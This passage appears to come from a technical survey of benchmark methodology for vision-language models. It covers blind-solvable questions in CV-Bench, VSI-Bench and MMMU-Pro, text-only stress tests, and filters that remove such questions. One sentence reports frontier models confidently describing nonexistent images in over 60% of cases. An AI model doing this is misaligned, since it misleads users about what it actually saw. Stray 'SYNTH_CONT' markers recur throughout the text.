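Shukor and colleagues, who had found encoder-free models equal or slightly better, compared the designs by validation loss, averaged over plain text, documents that mix text and images, and captions. For two designs, the difference in this average is

ΔL = (ΔL_text + ΔL_mixed + ΔL_caption) / 3

The loss on plain text doesn't depend on an image. In the models that Brown, Hoang and colleagues trained, the loss on mixed documents also barely differed between designs, so the difference in average loss was little more than a third of the difference in caption loss. At one budget, two of their 1.7B models had the same average loss, although the one with an encoder scored 4.8 points higher on the 16 benchmarks. Averaging therefore hid a difference between designs, as questions answerable without the image can.

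However, averaging can't be the whole explanation, because a lower learning rate for the encoder removes the difference itself. Shukor and colleagues had tried rates of a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the backbone's, but never the full rate. Brown, Hoang and colleagues retrained a 1B model to see what this does:

| Design | Encoder's learning rate | Caption loss | Average over 16 benchmarks |
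|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | same as backbone | 1.096 | 36.3 |
| Encoder | one tenth | 1.211 | 32.8 |
| Encoder | one hundredth | 1.230 | 31.2 |
| Encoder-free | none | 1.243 | 31.0 |

At a hundredth of the full learning rate, the encoder's lead over the encoder-free model shrinks from 5.3 points to 0.2. When the models were also trained on the pictures' original web captions, as in Shukor and colleagues' study, the encoder-free model reached the lower caption loss, which reproduces the earlier finding, but it still scored about a point lower on the benchmarks. This is good evidence that the low learning rate held back the encoder in the earlier study, although it comes from a reconstruction with other data, not a rerun of the original models.

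Brown, Hoang and colleagues prefer to measure the loss on captions alone, which has a correlation of −0.96 with the benchmark average across all their designs. It correlates most strongly with the OCR and chart scores, so it probably also favors designs that are good at reading text and charts.

SugarCrepe, a test of caption matching, gave a different result. A model has to rank the correct caption of a picture above one with a changed object, attribute or relation. On the items with replaced or swapped words, the 1.7B model with an encoder got 78.9% right and the encoder-free model 79.5%. With an unrelated picture, they got 64.7% and 66.8%. The correct picture therefore added 14.2 points for the model with an encoder and 12.7 for the encoder-free model, which reverses their order, although the differences between the models are small. Performance on this test does depend on the image to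 some extent, but the results don't show the deficit that is so clear in reading.

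## How CV-Bench was built and how much of it can be answered blind

CV-Bench supplies two of the four scores and about 70% of the questions in the vision-centric category, so claims about which encoder is best at perception depend heavily on it. However, some CV-Bench questions follow patterns that a language model can learn without images.

### From annotations to questions

Tong and colleagues wrote a program that generated multiple-choice questions from three existing datasets in which people had already marked the objects. ADE20K and COCO contain photographs with labeled objects. Omni3D also has a three-dimensional box around each object, which gives its distance from the camera.

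| Task | What the question asks | Images from | Questions | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | where one object is relative to another | ADE20K, COCO | 650 | 50% |
| Counting | how many objects of a kind there are | ADE20K, COCO | 788 | about 22.5% |
| Depth order | which of two objects is closer to the camera | Omni3D | 600 | 50% |
| Relative distance | which of two objects is closer to a third | Omni3D | 600 | 50% |

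In a photograph with several chairs, "the chair" could mean any of them, so the program draws colored boxes around the objects a question asks about. A depth question might ask whether the table in the red box or the bookcase in the blue box is closer to the camera. Relation questions ask whether one object is left or right of another, or above or below it. In counting questions, the wrong options are close to the right answer, for example 2, 3, 5 and 6 when the answer is 4. Some counting questions ask about an object that isn't there, so the answer is 0.

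For depth and distance, the program needs a definition of "closer" that works for large objects. A long table may begin in front of a chair and end behind it. Tong and colleagues count object A as closer than object B only if all of A is closer than any part of B, with some room to spare:

max d(corner of A) + δ < min d(corner of B)

Here d is the distance from the camera or, in the distance task, from the third object, and δ is a fixed margin. The rule excludes ambiguous pairs, but it also excludes pairs with nearly equal distances, which would be the best test of depth perception.

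People then inspected every question and accepted, corrected or rejected it. Missing annotations were a common problem. If the original annotators had marked only three of five cups, the program would have given 3 as the right answer. The inspectors corrected such counts when the objects were clearly distinct and rejected the question when they weren't.

The result has 2,638 questions, 8.8 times as many as MMVP and about 3.5 times as many as RealWorldQA. The overall score gives equal weight to the two halves of the benchmark:

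overall = ½ × [ ½ × (COCO + ADE20K) + Omni3D ]

Three of CV-Bench's four tasks have only two options, so guessing scores about 42% overall. Each 3D task has only 600 questions, so two encoders' total scores on the depth task would have to differ by nearly six points for us to rule out chance.

### Training a text-only model on the test questions

Brown and colleagues developed the Test-set Stress-Test in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* to find statistical shortcuts that ordinary blind tests can miss. They shuffle a benchmark's questions and split them into five parts, called folds. They train Qwen2-7B, a language model that can't process images, on the questions, options and correct answers of four folds, then score it on the fifth. They do this five times, with a fresh copy of the model and a different test fold each time, so every question gets a score from a copy that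 didn't train on it.

For a multiple-choice question x in fold k, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option:

s(x) = p₋ₖ( correct option | question, options )

The subscript −k means that the model trained on every fold except k, and the probabilities of the options are rescaled to add up to 1. If the trained model gives the books a probability of 0.75 and the table 0.25, and the books are closer, s(x) is 0.75. For questions with a numerical answer, s(x) is a measure of how near the model's number is to the right one. The score for the whole benchmark is the average over its N questions:

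stress-test score = (1/N) Σ s(x)

A high score doesn't yet show that the model learned anything from the test set, because it may have known the answers beforehand. So Brown and colleagues also compute s₀(x), the score of the same model before this training, and subtract:

gain on one question = s(x) − s₀(x)

gain on the benchmark = stress-test score − untrained score

The table gives their results and, for comparison, the blind accuracy on multiple-choice questions of GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI. The gains were calculated from unrounded scores.

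| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, stress test | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not tested |

The Qwen figures are average probabilities, not accuracies, so they aren't directly comparable with the last column. A model that gave the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every two-option question would score 60 here but answer every question correctly.

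The gain on CV-Bench is uncertain. Before training, Qwen often began its reply with a word instead of an option letter. When Brown and colleagues couldn't find an option in such a reply, they gave it the score expected from a random guess. Counting those replies as wrong would raise the gain to 18.4 points, but part of that would come from learning the answer format. The gain also varied across repeated runs, from about 13 to 18 points. On MMMU, the gain is −0.7 measured by probability and +5.4 measured by accuracy, so a gain of about five points is weak evidence of a shortcut. Even the lowest gain on CV-Bench is well above that.

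A second, simpler method supports the result. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on features such as the names of the two objects and how far each offered number is from the usual count. It answered 56.1% of CV-Bench questions correctly, against 41.8% for guessing. Several questions can share an image, so the forest might have learned facts from some questions that helped it answer others. That explains almost none of its success, because it still scored 55.7% when Brown and colleagues kept all questions about an image in the same cross-validation fold.

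We can use the formula for blind scores from the simple model of a benchmark score to turn the forest's accuracy into a share of questions. If it got every blind-solvable question right and guessed on the rest, the share b would be

b = (0.561 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418) = 0.25

A model that had learned CV-Bench's patterns could then answer about a quarter of the benchmark without the images, or more if the forest got some of those questions wrong.

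### Knowledge and statistical shortcuts

MMMU and CV-Bench are both partly answerable without images, but for different reasons. GPT-4o gets 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions right without the images, yet training Qwen on other MMMU questions hardly helps it. The exam questions have little in common, so knowing the answer to one in accounting doesn't help with one in anatomy. GPT-4o must be using knowledge shortcuts, or possibly some of the questions were in its pretraining data. Brown and colleagues illustrate knowledge shortcuts with the question "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer roughly from the usual size of refrigerators.

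GPT-4o scores 44.8% on CV-Bench without the image, only three points above guessing, so its knowledge evidently doesn't help much. But a much weaker model gains at least 13 points by training on other CV-Bench questions, so the questions must share statistical regularities that work as shortcuts. A researcher who tested only GPT-4o would miss these shortcuts and conclude that the benchmark needs the image. VSI-Bench, whose questions also come from templates, has such shortcuts too. More than half of its counting questions have the answer 2.

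A blind score alone can't detect the second kind. Untrained Qwen scores 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench, so the two benchmarks look equally hard to answer blind. But training adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

The two kinds of shortcut also cause different errors in a design-space study. A knowledge shortcut favors the model with the better language backbone, whatever the training data, while a statistical shortcut helps only models whose training data contained the same regularities.

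Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a small gain doesn't prove a benchmark is free of statistical shortcuts, because a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

### Books and bookcases

In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that offer them as an option, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that offer one. A model can therefore do well on these questions by always choosing books and never choosing a bookcase.

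The likely reason is how people furnish and photograph rooms, with books on a desk or table in the foreground and a bookcase against the far wall. The definition of "closer" probably strengthens the pattern, since a bookcase counts as closer only if all of it is nearer than any part of the other object. Each question is fair on its own, so someone checking them one at a time would miss the pattern.

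These two rules cover at most 106 of the 600 depth questions. If no question offers both objects, following the rules gets 102 questions right instead of the 53 expected from guessing, and raises the depth score by about eight points. Many weaker rules about other objects could raise it further.

But depth questions can't account for the whole result. The forest answered about 1,480 questions correctly, roughly 377 more than guessing would. Even a perfect score on depth would add only 300 correct answers over guessing, so at least 77 must come from the other three tasks. Some may come from the answer options in the counting task. If the wrong numbers usually lie on both sides of the right one, as in the example with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, choosing the middle number would often work. Brown and colleagues don't break down the gain by task, so we can't tell whether models use this pattern.

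The shortcut in the depth task works only because the question names the objects. If the question asked only whether the red or the blue box is closer to the camera, a blind model would have to guess.

### Text-only results for each task

Madaan and colleagues included the images from ADE20K, COCO and Omni3D in their image-shuffling test. They did not train the three Cambrian-1 models on the test set, so the majority votes below mainly reflect knowledge shortcuts and patterns the models had already learned. The last column adds the theoretical chance level.

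| Questions | Right image | Text only | Random condition | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, relation | 81 | 56 | 35 | 50 |
| COCO, relation | 88 | 54 | 32 | 50 |
| ADE20K, counting | 53 | 13 | 21 | about 22.5 |
| COCO, counting | 74 | 4 | 22 | about 22.5 |
| Omni3D, depth and distance | 76 | 60 | 51 | 50 |

On the relation questions, text alone scores only four to six points above the 50% expected from guessing, which is two to three times the standard error for 650 questions. Common sense could explain this small effect, since a ceiling lamp, for example, is usually above a sofa. Madaan and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that these questions depend strongly on text, because text alone scores more than 20 points above the random condition. But the random condition probably scores so low because it supplies a question from another item, and a question such as "How many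 cups are there?" doesn't fit the options "left" and "right".

On counting questions, models score well below chance without the right photograph, probably because the wrong ones mislead them. The 4% on COCO is good evidence that the models use the image, but it doesn't show that the questions can't be answered without one. A model given no image might score higher by guessing a common number.

Text alone helps on the Omni3D questions. The vote scores 60%, seven standard errors above guessing, and the three models individually score 57%, 58% and 62%. The models have apparently learned from other data which objects tend to be in the foreground. Madaan and colleagues also tested newer models, including Qwen3-VL 8B, which scored 93% with the right image and only 49% with a wrong one. It may rely less on such patterns than the older models, or it may base its answers more on the wrong image.

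### Questions that need the image but not depth perception

A benchmark can require the image and still not test what its designers intended. Sun, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling 3D Modeling from Spatial Reasoning*, answered CV-Bench's 3D questions with two rules that use only the positions of the colored boxes in the picture. For depth, the rule picks the object whose box reaches lower in the picture, since objects on the floor appear lower when they are closer to the camera. It gets 512 of 600 questions right (85.3%). For distance, the rule picks the object whose box is closer to the reference object's box in the flat picture, and it gets 481 of 600 right (80.2%).

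These shortcuts require the image, because a model has to locate the boxes first. But they work even if the encoder preserves only the rough position of a few colored lines, so a high score doesn't show that the encoder's features represent depth.

Sun and colleagues divided the questions by whether the rule gives the right answer and tested Qwen3-VL-8B on both groups:

| Task | Rule right | Rule wrong |
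|---|---|---|
| Depth | 96.1% of 512 questions | 92.0% of 88 questions |
| Distance | 99.0% of 481 questions | 52.9% of 119 questions |

On depth questions, the model barely relies on the rule. On distance questions, it does no better than chance when the rule fails, which suggests that it mostly judges distance in the two-dimensional image. But part of the drop may have another cause. Sun and colleagues' own system, which estimates the objects' positions in three dimensions before answering, also falls from 95.8% to 74.8%, so the second group of distance questions must be harder in other ways too.

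The margin in the definition of "closer" makes things easier still. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Reasoning with Geometry*, measured how different the two distances in each question are:

g = |d_A − d_B| / max(d_A, d_B)

Every question in the 3D half has a gap g of at least 0.16, so if the farther object is 3 meters away, the nearer one is at most about 2.5 meters away. 3DCueBench tests finer judgments with 800 questions that include smaller gaps. The picture rules give the right answer to half of these questions and the wrong answer to the other half. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 87.1% on CV-Bench's 3D questions and 66.8% on 3DCueBench, counting an answer only if it was right with the options in both orders. The smaller gaps account for some of this difference, so the failure of the picture rules can't explain all of it.

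In the version of CV-Bench that Yang and colleagues used for these scores, the question text includes the boxes' coordinates. A language model without the image could apply the lower-box rule to them and answer about 85% of the depth questions correctly. Information from the image would then reach the backbone without passing through the vision encoder, as with the recognized words in the TextVQA prompt.

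### Models don't train on the test set

One objection to the stress test is that nobody evaluates a model trained on four fifths of the test questions. If ordinary models never see the answers, they can't learn that books are nearly always closer, and the 60.3 on CV-Bench has no bearing on their scores.

Brown and colleagues answer this with an experiment on VSI-Bench. They used its templates to generate 10,000 new questions about rooms from the training portions of the same scene collections. No test question was among them. They then trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a VLM for videos, on the new questions:

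| LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench | With the video | Blind | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Improvement | 20.4 | 18.8 | 1.6 |

A leaderboard would show a 20-point improvement in spatial understanding. The same training improved the model by almost as much when it couldn't watch the videos. The new questions evidently carry the same regularities as the test, because the same program wrote both and the same kinds of rooms appear in both. (Brown and colleagues also tried removing the most predictable questions from VSI-Bench, which lowered the trained model's blind score.)

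This experiment used VSI-Bench, and how far its results apply to CV-Bench depends on a model's training data. CV-Bench's questions also come from a program and public datasets, so anyone can generate more of them. A model trained on thousands of generated questions about which object is closer could easily learn the pattern with the books. A model trained on general visual questions has less opportunity to learn it. The stress test may also pick up chance patterns in CV-Bench's 2,638 questions that separate training data wouldn't share. Most models can therefore probably answer more of CV-Bench without images than the untrained version of Qwen could, but less than the trained version.

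If one variant in a study trains on spatial questions of this kind and another doesn't, their CV-Bench scores aren't comparable without a blind score for each. The problem is less serious when all variants train on the same data.

### Which tasks to use for comparing encoders

Counting deserves the most weight. A low chance level leaves more room for differences between encoders, and the models that Madaan and colleagues tested clearly used the image. It also still has room at the top. *SpatialThinker* (2025) reports separate scores for each task:

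| Model | Counting | Relation | Depth | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.9 | 82.2 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65.9 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5 | 68.3 | 94.5 | 92.2 | 88.6 |

Some of the remaining room for improvement may not be real. Gemini-1.5-Pro, which is much older than GPT-5, scored 70.4% on counting, so wrong or ambiguous counts in the benchmark may be limiting all of these models' scores. Nobody has published stress-test results for counting alone, so a study that relies on the 788 counting questions should run the test on them.

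The relation task is also useful, since models given only the text score only about five points above guessing. But strong models score close to the maximum, so the task is better suited to comparing small models.

The depth and distance tasks are of little use for comparing encoders in the usual design-space study. When Tong and colleagues updated the encoder's weights in training, 12 of their 13 models scored between 53.4% and 59.1% on the 3D half. The finished Cambrian-1 models scored 57–62% on the same questions when given the wrong image. I-JEPA, an encoder trained on images alone that did poorly on most other benchmarks, had the highest of the 13 scores, while the large SigLIP encoder with the best overall average scored only 53.9%. On the 2D half, scores ranged from 43.4% to 61.6%, and the same SigLIP model came first.

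The same doubt applies to the 65.2% that Brown, Hoang and colleagues measured on the 3D half for the encoder pretrained with WebSSL. The score could reflect depth perception, but a model could also achieve most of it from the names of the objects. Running the WebSSL model without the image would help distinguish between these explanations.

With stronger models, the 3D half is more informative, especially on the questions where the picture rules fail. But there are only 207 of those, fewer than the 300 in MMVP.

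## Whether rankings change when blind-solvable questions are removed

The obvious remedy is to remove blind-solvable questions and rank the models on the rest, as Chen and colleagues did when they built MMStar. Several groups have since filtered existing benchmarks and compared the rankings before and after. Scores fall sharply, but the rankings change little, and the filter itself causes some of the changes.

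### What a perfect filter would do

In the simple model of a benchmark score, b is the share of blind-solvable questions, t is a VLM's accuracy on those, and v is its accuracy on the questions that need the image. A perfect filter leaves only the second kind, so the difference between two VLMs changes from

b(t1 − t2) + (1 − b)(v1 − v2)

to v1 − v2. If the VLMs have different backbones, their order can change, because the stronger language model loses the points it earned from text. If they share a backbone and have the same t, the difference only grows, and their order on that benchmark stays the same.

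Their order in an average over several benchmarks can still change, because filtering gives more influence to benchmarks that had many blind-solvable questions. Suppose that half of a science benchmark is blind-solvable and that encoder A leads encoder B by 8 points on the other half. On a reading benchmark with no blind-solvable questions, A trails by 5 points. A's lead in the average is then

before filtering: (0.5 × 8 − 5) / 2 = −0.5

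after filtering: (8 − 5) / 2 = +1.5

Encoder A moves into first place, although the two encoders were already in the right order on both benchmarks. Whether the new average is better depends on how much science questions should count.

### How much leading models answer blind

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. They used two sets of questions about videos (Video-MME and Video-MMMU), three medical or biological sets (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM), and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. They removed the images but kept the usual prompts, most of which tell the model to answer from the image.

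Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their normal scores on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. These ratios make the problem look worse than it is, because they include lucky guesses. VQA-RAD has only yes/no questions, so a model that normally scores 75% could keep two thirds of its score by guessing. But the blind scores were also well above chance on formats where guessing is less likely to succeed. GPT-5.1 got 43.8% of MicroVQA's five-option questions right without the microscope images, where guessing would give 20%. It also got 47.9% of MMMU-Pro right, even though that benchmark's designers had already removed questions that earlier language models could answer from text.

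Refusals probably lowered these scores less than they did for older models. Asadi and colleagues asked frontier models 200 questions about missing images, and the models confidently described the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time.

When GPT-5.1 was told that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with a reason, its score fell on all three benchmarks tested this way, and in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues think that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it is prompted as if an image were present, but not when it is told to guess. That may be right, but they tested only one model, and the request for a reason could also have affected its answers. In any case, a filter that tells models to guess will probably miss some blind-solvable questions.

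A filter that uses models not trained on the benchmark's questions can also miss statistical shortcuts. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions from the training set of ReXVQA, a large collection of questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test set, it outscored all the frontier VLMs and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison favors the small model, since the radiologists and presumably the VLMs hadn't been trained on 100,000 similar questions.

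### Removing whatever any candidate answers blind

The filter that Asadi and colleagues propose, B-Clean, has four steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and record which questions it gets right.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models got right.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, if there is one, and remove the test questions that this model gets right.
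4. Test all the models with images on the remaining questions.

They applied it to three benchmarks and three models, skipping the optional step. It removed 75.3% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% in MicroVQA.

| Benchmark and test | Questions | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, with images | 1,730 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 68.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, blind | 1,730 | 44.6 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
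| MMMU-Pro, cleaned | 428 | 72.8 | 67.1 | 68.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, with images | 2,000 | 77.8 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, blind | 2,000 | 37.9 | 43.9 | 49.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, cleaned | 514 | 52.3 | 41.1 | 39.1 |
| MicroVQA, with images | 1,042 | 68.8 | 61.5 | 63.5 |
| MicroVQA, blind | 1,042 | 32.1 | 43.8 | 44.9 |
| MicroVQA, cleaned | 240 | 23.2 | 15.4 | 22.1 |

Gemini-3-Pro stays first on all three benchmarks. It also has the lowest blind score on each, so its lead evidently doesn't come from answering without the image. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swap places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. On MedXpertQA-MM they were practically tied throughout, differing by 0.4 points before the blind-solvable questions were removed (standard error about 1.5) and by 2.0 points after (standard error about 3).

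On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 loses its 8-point lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro when the blind-solvable questions are removed. Asadi and colleagues take changes in order like this as a sign that answers from text had inflated the original rankings. But Gemini-2.5-Pro had the higher blind score, so this doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 was ahead. The scores also imply that Gemini-2.5-Pro got 68% of the removed questions right with the images, hardly more than the 66% it got right without the images. Perhaps the full-benchmark scores come from a different test set-up, since all three are whole percentages, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

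### Which models do the filtering

B-Clean removes questions that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image, so it is unfair to compare these models with one that was not used in the filtering. The new model would still get credit for lucky guesses and for any blind-solvable questions that only it can answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against such comparisons for this reason. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar bias in language-only tests, where questions collected to defeat a particular model lowered that model's score disproportionately.

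*MMGist* describes a filter based on five "inspectors", mostly small or cheap models from different companies. Each inspector answered 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks eight times without the images, which gave the blind scores of 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU mentioned earlier. The filter removed 9,465 questions (40.7%) because the inspectors' average accuracy was above 80% on a yes/no question or above 50% on any other question. Two more filters then removed questions that almost every model could answer with the image, as well as questions with faulty answers or wording, which left 7,262.

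The filtering lowered the average score of 27 models by 20.3 points but hardly changed their order. The rank correlation before and after filtering is 0.98, the top three models stayed the same, and 21 of the 27 moved by at most one place. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of the six inspectors in the table, fell furthest.

| Model | Inspector | Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after |
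|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | no | 70.0 | 49.8 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | yes | 69.6 | 54.1 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | yes | 69.6 | 50.6 | 7 | 7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | yes | 69.6 | 51.3 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-5-Mini | yes | 66.8 | 43.4 | 12 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | yes | 58.3 | 30.3 | 18 | 22 |

GPT-5 fell three places largely because it had been only 0.4 points ahead of the next three models. The five inspectors lost 20.8 points on average, about the same as all 27 models, so Haiku's 28-point fall may not be a penalty for being an inspector. Averaging over several inspectors may also have reduced any such penalty for each one. The published scores combine all three filters, so we can't tell how many of the rank changes came from removing blind-solvable questions.

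Filtering only with models that are not in the ranking would avoid the penalty, but it would remove only the questions those models can answer blind. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a test of this on legal multiple-choice questions, with models shown only the answer options. The researchers filtered the questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% on the ones they kept. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same questions. The high blind scores on MMMU-Pro suggest that the same happens with image questions.

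### Removing lucky guesses

A model sometimes guesses correctly on a question that really does need the image. If M models guess independently among N options, the chance that at least one is right, as *DatBench* notes, is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^M

If B-Clean's three models guess independently and at random on MicroVQA's five-option questions, the chance that at least one answers correctly is 49%. B-Clean would then remove about half of the questions that need the image, along with the blind-solvable ones. In that case, only about 55% of MicroVQA is blind-solvable, though the filter removed 77%.

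This selection also affects the scores with images. GPT-5.1 scores 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. This is probably because a model often gives the same answer with and without the image, and the filter kept only questions on which its blind answer was wrong. A model that ignored the images and always repeated its blind answers would score zero. None of the three models scores much above chance, so the cleaned MicroVQA provides little evidence about which of them uses images best.

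Asking several models several times, as in MMGist, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the five inspectors made a new random guess each time on a four-option question, their average accuracy would almost never exceed 50%. But if each repeated the same guess every time, three or more would be right on about 10% of questions, which would put the average above 50%.

Removing blind-solvable questions can ruin a yes/no benchmark if the models used to identify them share a preference for one answer. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Kang and Lee, 2026) counts a question as blind-solvable if a group of models averages at least two thirds on it without the image. On POPE, exactly 4,500 of the 9,000 questions met this criterion. Half of POPE's answers are "yes" and half are "no", so the models had almost certainly given the same answer to every question when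 they couldn't see the image. If so, the filter removed all the questions with that answer, and a model could now get a perfect score by always giving the other one.

The same method marked 883 of CV-Bench's 2,638 questions (33%) as blind-solvable. That is more than the quarter estimated from the random forest's accuracy, but shared preferences may have inflated this figure too, because most CV-Bench questions have two options. The 53% for AI2D is more believable because its questions have four options and other methods also find about half of them blind-solvable.

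### Removing the most predictable questions

Brown and colleagues use the scores from their Test-set Stress-Test, s(x), to choose which questions to remove. A high s(x) means a text-only model trained on the other test questions can predict the answer. Iterative Bias Pruning removes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, retrains the text-only model on the rest, and calculates new scores. It repeats this until it has removed a set number of questions or no remaining score is above a chosen threshold. Retraining is necessary because removing questions changes the patterns in the rest. For example, if most counting answers are 2 and pruning removes many of those questions, the most common answer may become 3.

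They also made a smaller version of VSI-Bench, called VSI-Bench-Debiased, by a different method. They wrote rules by hand for each question type, based only on answer statistics. One rule removes questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. The rules removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%).

The main test used the LLaVA-Video-7B model that had trained on questions from VSI-Bench's own templates. On VSI-Bench-Debiased, its blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The vision-blind gap therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. To check that this wasn't just an effect of having fewer questions, Brown and colleagues also removed the same number at random:

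| Method | Share removed | Gap | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 | |
| Iterative pruning within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Iterative pruning, same share of each question type | 54.0% | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Iterative pruning, hand-set share of each question type | 54.0% | 14.5–14.7 | 12.4 |
| Hand-written rules | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The choice of questions matters, and the hand-written rules work best, but they also removed many questions on which the video helped. The gap on the removed questions, calculated from the published scores, was 8.7 points. If the video had been useless on all of them, the gap on the remaining questions would have risen to about 27 points.

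The new version of the benchmark changed the order of the seven models that Brown and colleagues tested. With the video, InternVL3-9B rose from fifth to third, passing the 26B and 8B versions of InternVL2.5. It now leads them by 3.1 and 4.0 points, the same margins as without the video. It rose because it is better at answering the remaining questions blind, not because it gains more from the video.

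A change in the mix of questions may have contributed. The rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the easy ones' share of the benchmark rose from 4% to 9%. This favors models that are good at them. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate test, not a replacement for the original.

As a control, they pruned MMMU, where training on other test questions barely helps a text-only model. They removed the 100 multiple-choice questions whose s(x) rose most after that training. The gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals. This suggests that pruning doesn't widen the gap where there are few statistical shortcuts. The evidence is weak, though, because the same model's gap didn't grow on VSI-Bench-Debiased either. MMMU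 may still need filtering, because its blind-solvable questions mostly involve knowledge shortcuts, which a filter based on what a model learns from the test set isn't designed to find.

There is also no single correct set of questions to remove. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with Llama-3-8B as the text-only model, only about 60% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions stayed the same. A re-ranking that depends on one filter is therefore not very convincing.

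### What this means for similar designs

The correlation of 0.98 in *MMGist* is less reassuring than it looks because the 27 models originally scored between 39.7 and 77.3, a range so wide that almost any selection of questions would put the best ones above the worst. *DatBench* makes the same point about its own 27 models, noting that even small random subsets largely preserve their order. Design variants are often only a few points apart, so their order can change much more easily.

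Rankings are less reliable when there are fewer questions. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports that the order of models changed substantially between equally difficult random subsets of a larger pool, each about the size of BLINK, a test of visual perception. MMGist keeps 15.7% of MMMU, or about 141 questions. On those questions, two encoders' total scores would have to differ by about 11 points before we could rule out chance, compared with 4.4 points on the full benchmark.

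Even a perfect filter doesn't make it easier to detect a difference between two encoders with the same backbone. In the earlier example with 900 questions, half of them blind-solvable, filtering doubles the difference from 5 to 10 points but raises the standard error to 3.3 points. The difference is then 3.0 standard errors, the same as in a question-by-question comparison on the full benchmark. Filtering is still useful for estimating the size of the visual difference.

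These rankings all compare finished models, which differ in backbone, size and training data. Nobody seems to have published a re-ranking of matched design variants after removing blind-solvable questions. The closest experiment is by Ok and colleagues, who trained versions of Qwen2-VL-2B on ScienceQA with different learning rates and ranked them on 5% of the test questions. They chose those questions in two ways, one based only on how much models' answers varied, and another that also favored questions that seemed to depend on the image and a wider range of content across the set. The second method's rankings had a higher rank correlation with the full-test rankings, by 0.08 on average. For 30 different models, the advantage was only 0.02. Rankings of similar models therefore seem more sensitive to the choice of questions, but these versions differed in training settings, not design.

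Researchers could use the models that Karamcheti and colleagues released to test the still untested question of whether removing blind-solvable questions changes the rankings. To treat all variants equally, they could filter the questions with a separate model that has the same backbone and training data but saw only blank images during training. They would also need to remove the same number of questions at random many times, keeping the mix of question types the same. If filtering changed the encoder ranking no more than random removal did, the change would not be evidence that blind-solvable questions had distorted the original ranking.

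## Finding where visual information is lost inside a model

Even if every question in a benchmark needs the image, a low score doesn't show which part of a VLM is responsible. If a model can't tell which of two chairs is closer to the camera, its encoder may not represent depth, its connector may lose the information, or its backbone may receive the information but not use it. To tell these cases apart, researchers test the features inside the model as well as its answers.

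### Readouts at each stage

A *readout* takes an answer directly from a model's features, so the backbone doesn't have to write one. The simplest readouts compare feature vectors. Others are *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property of the image, such as the number of objects, from the model's internal activations. Readouts after each part can point to the cause of a poor answer:

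| After the encoder | After the connector | VLM's answer | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor | poor | poor | the encoder lacks the information |
| good | poor | poor | the connector loses it |
| good | good | poor | the backbone doesn't use it |

This reasoning relies on a rule from information theory. For a property Y of the image, an encoder V and a connector F,

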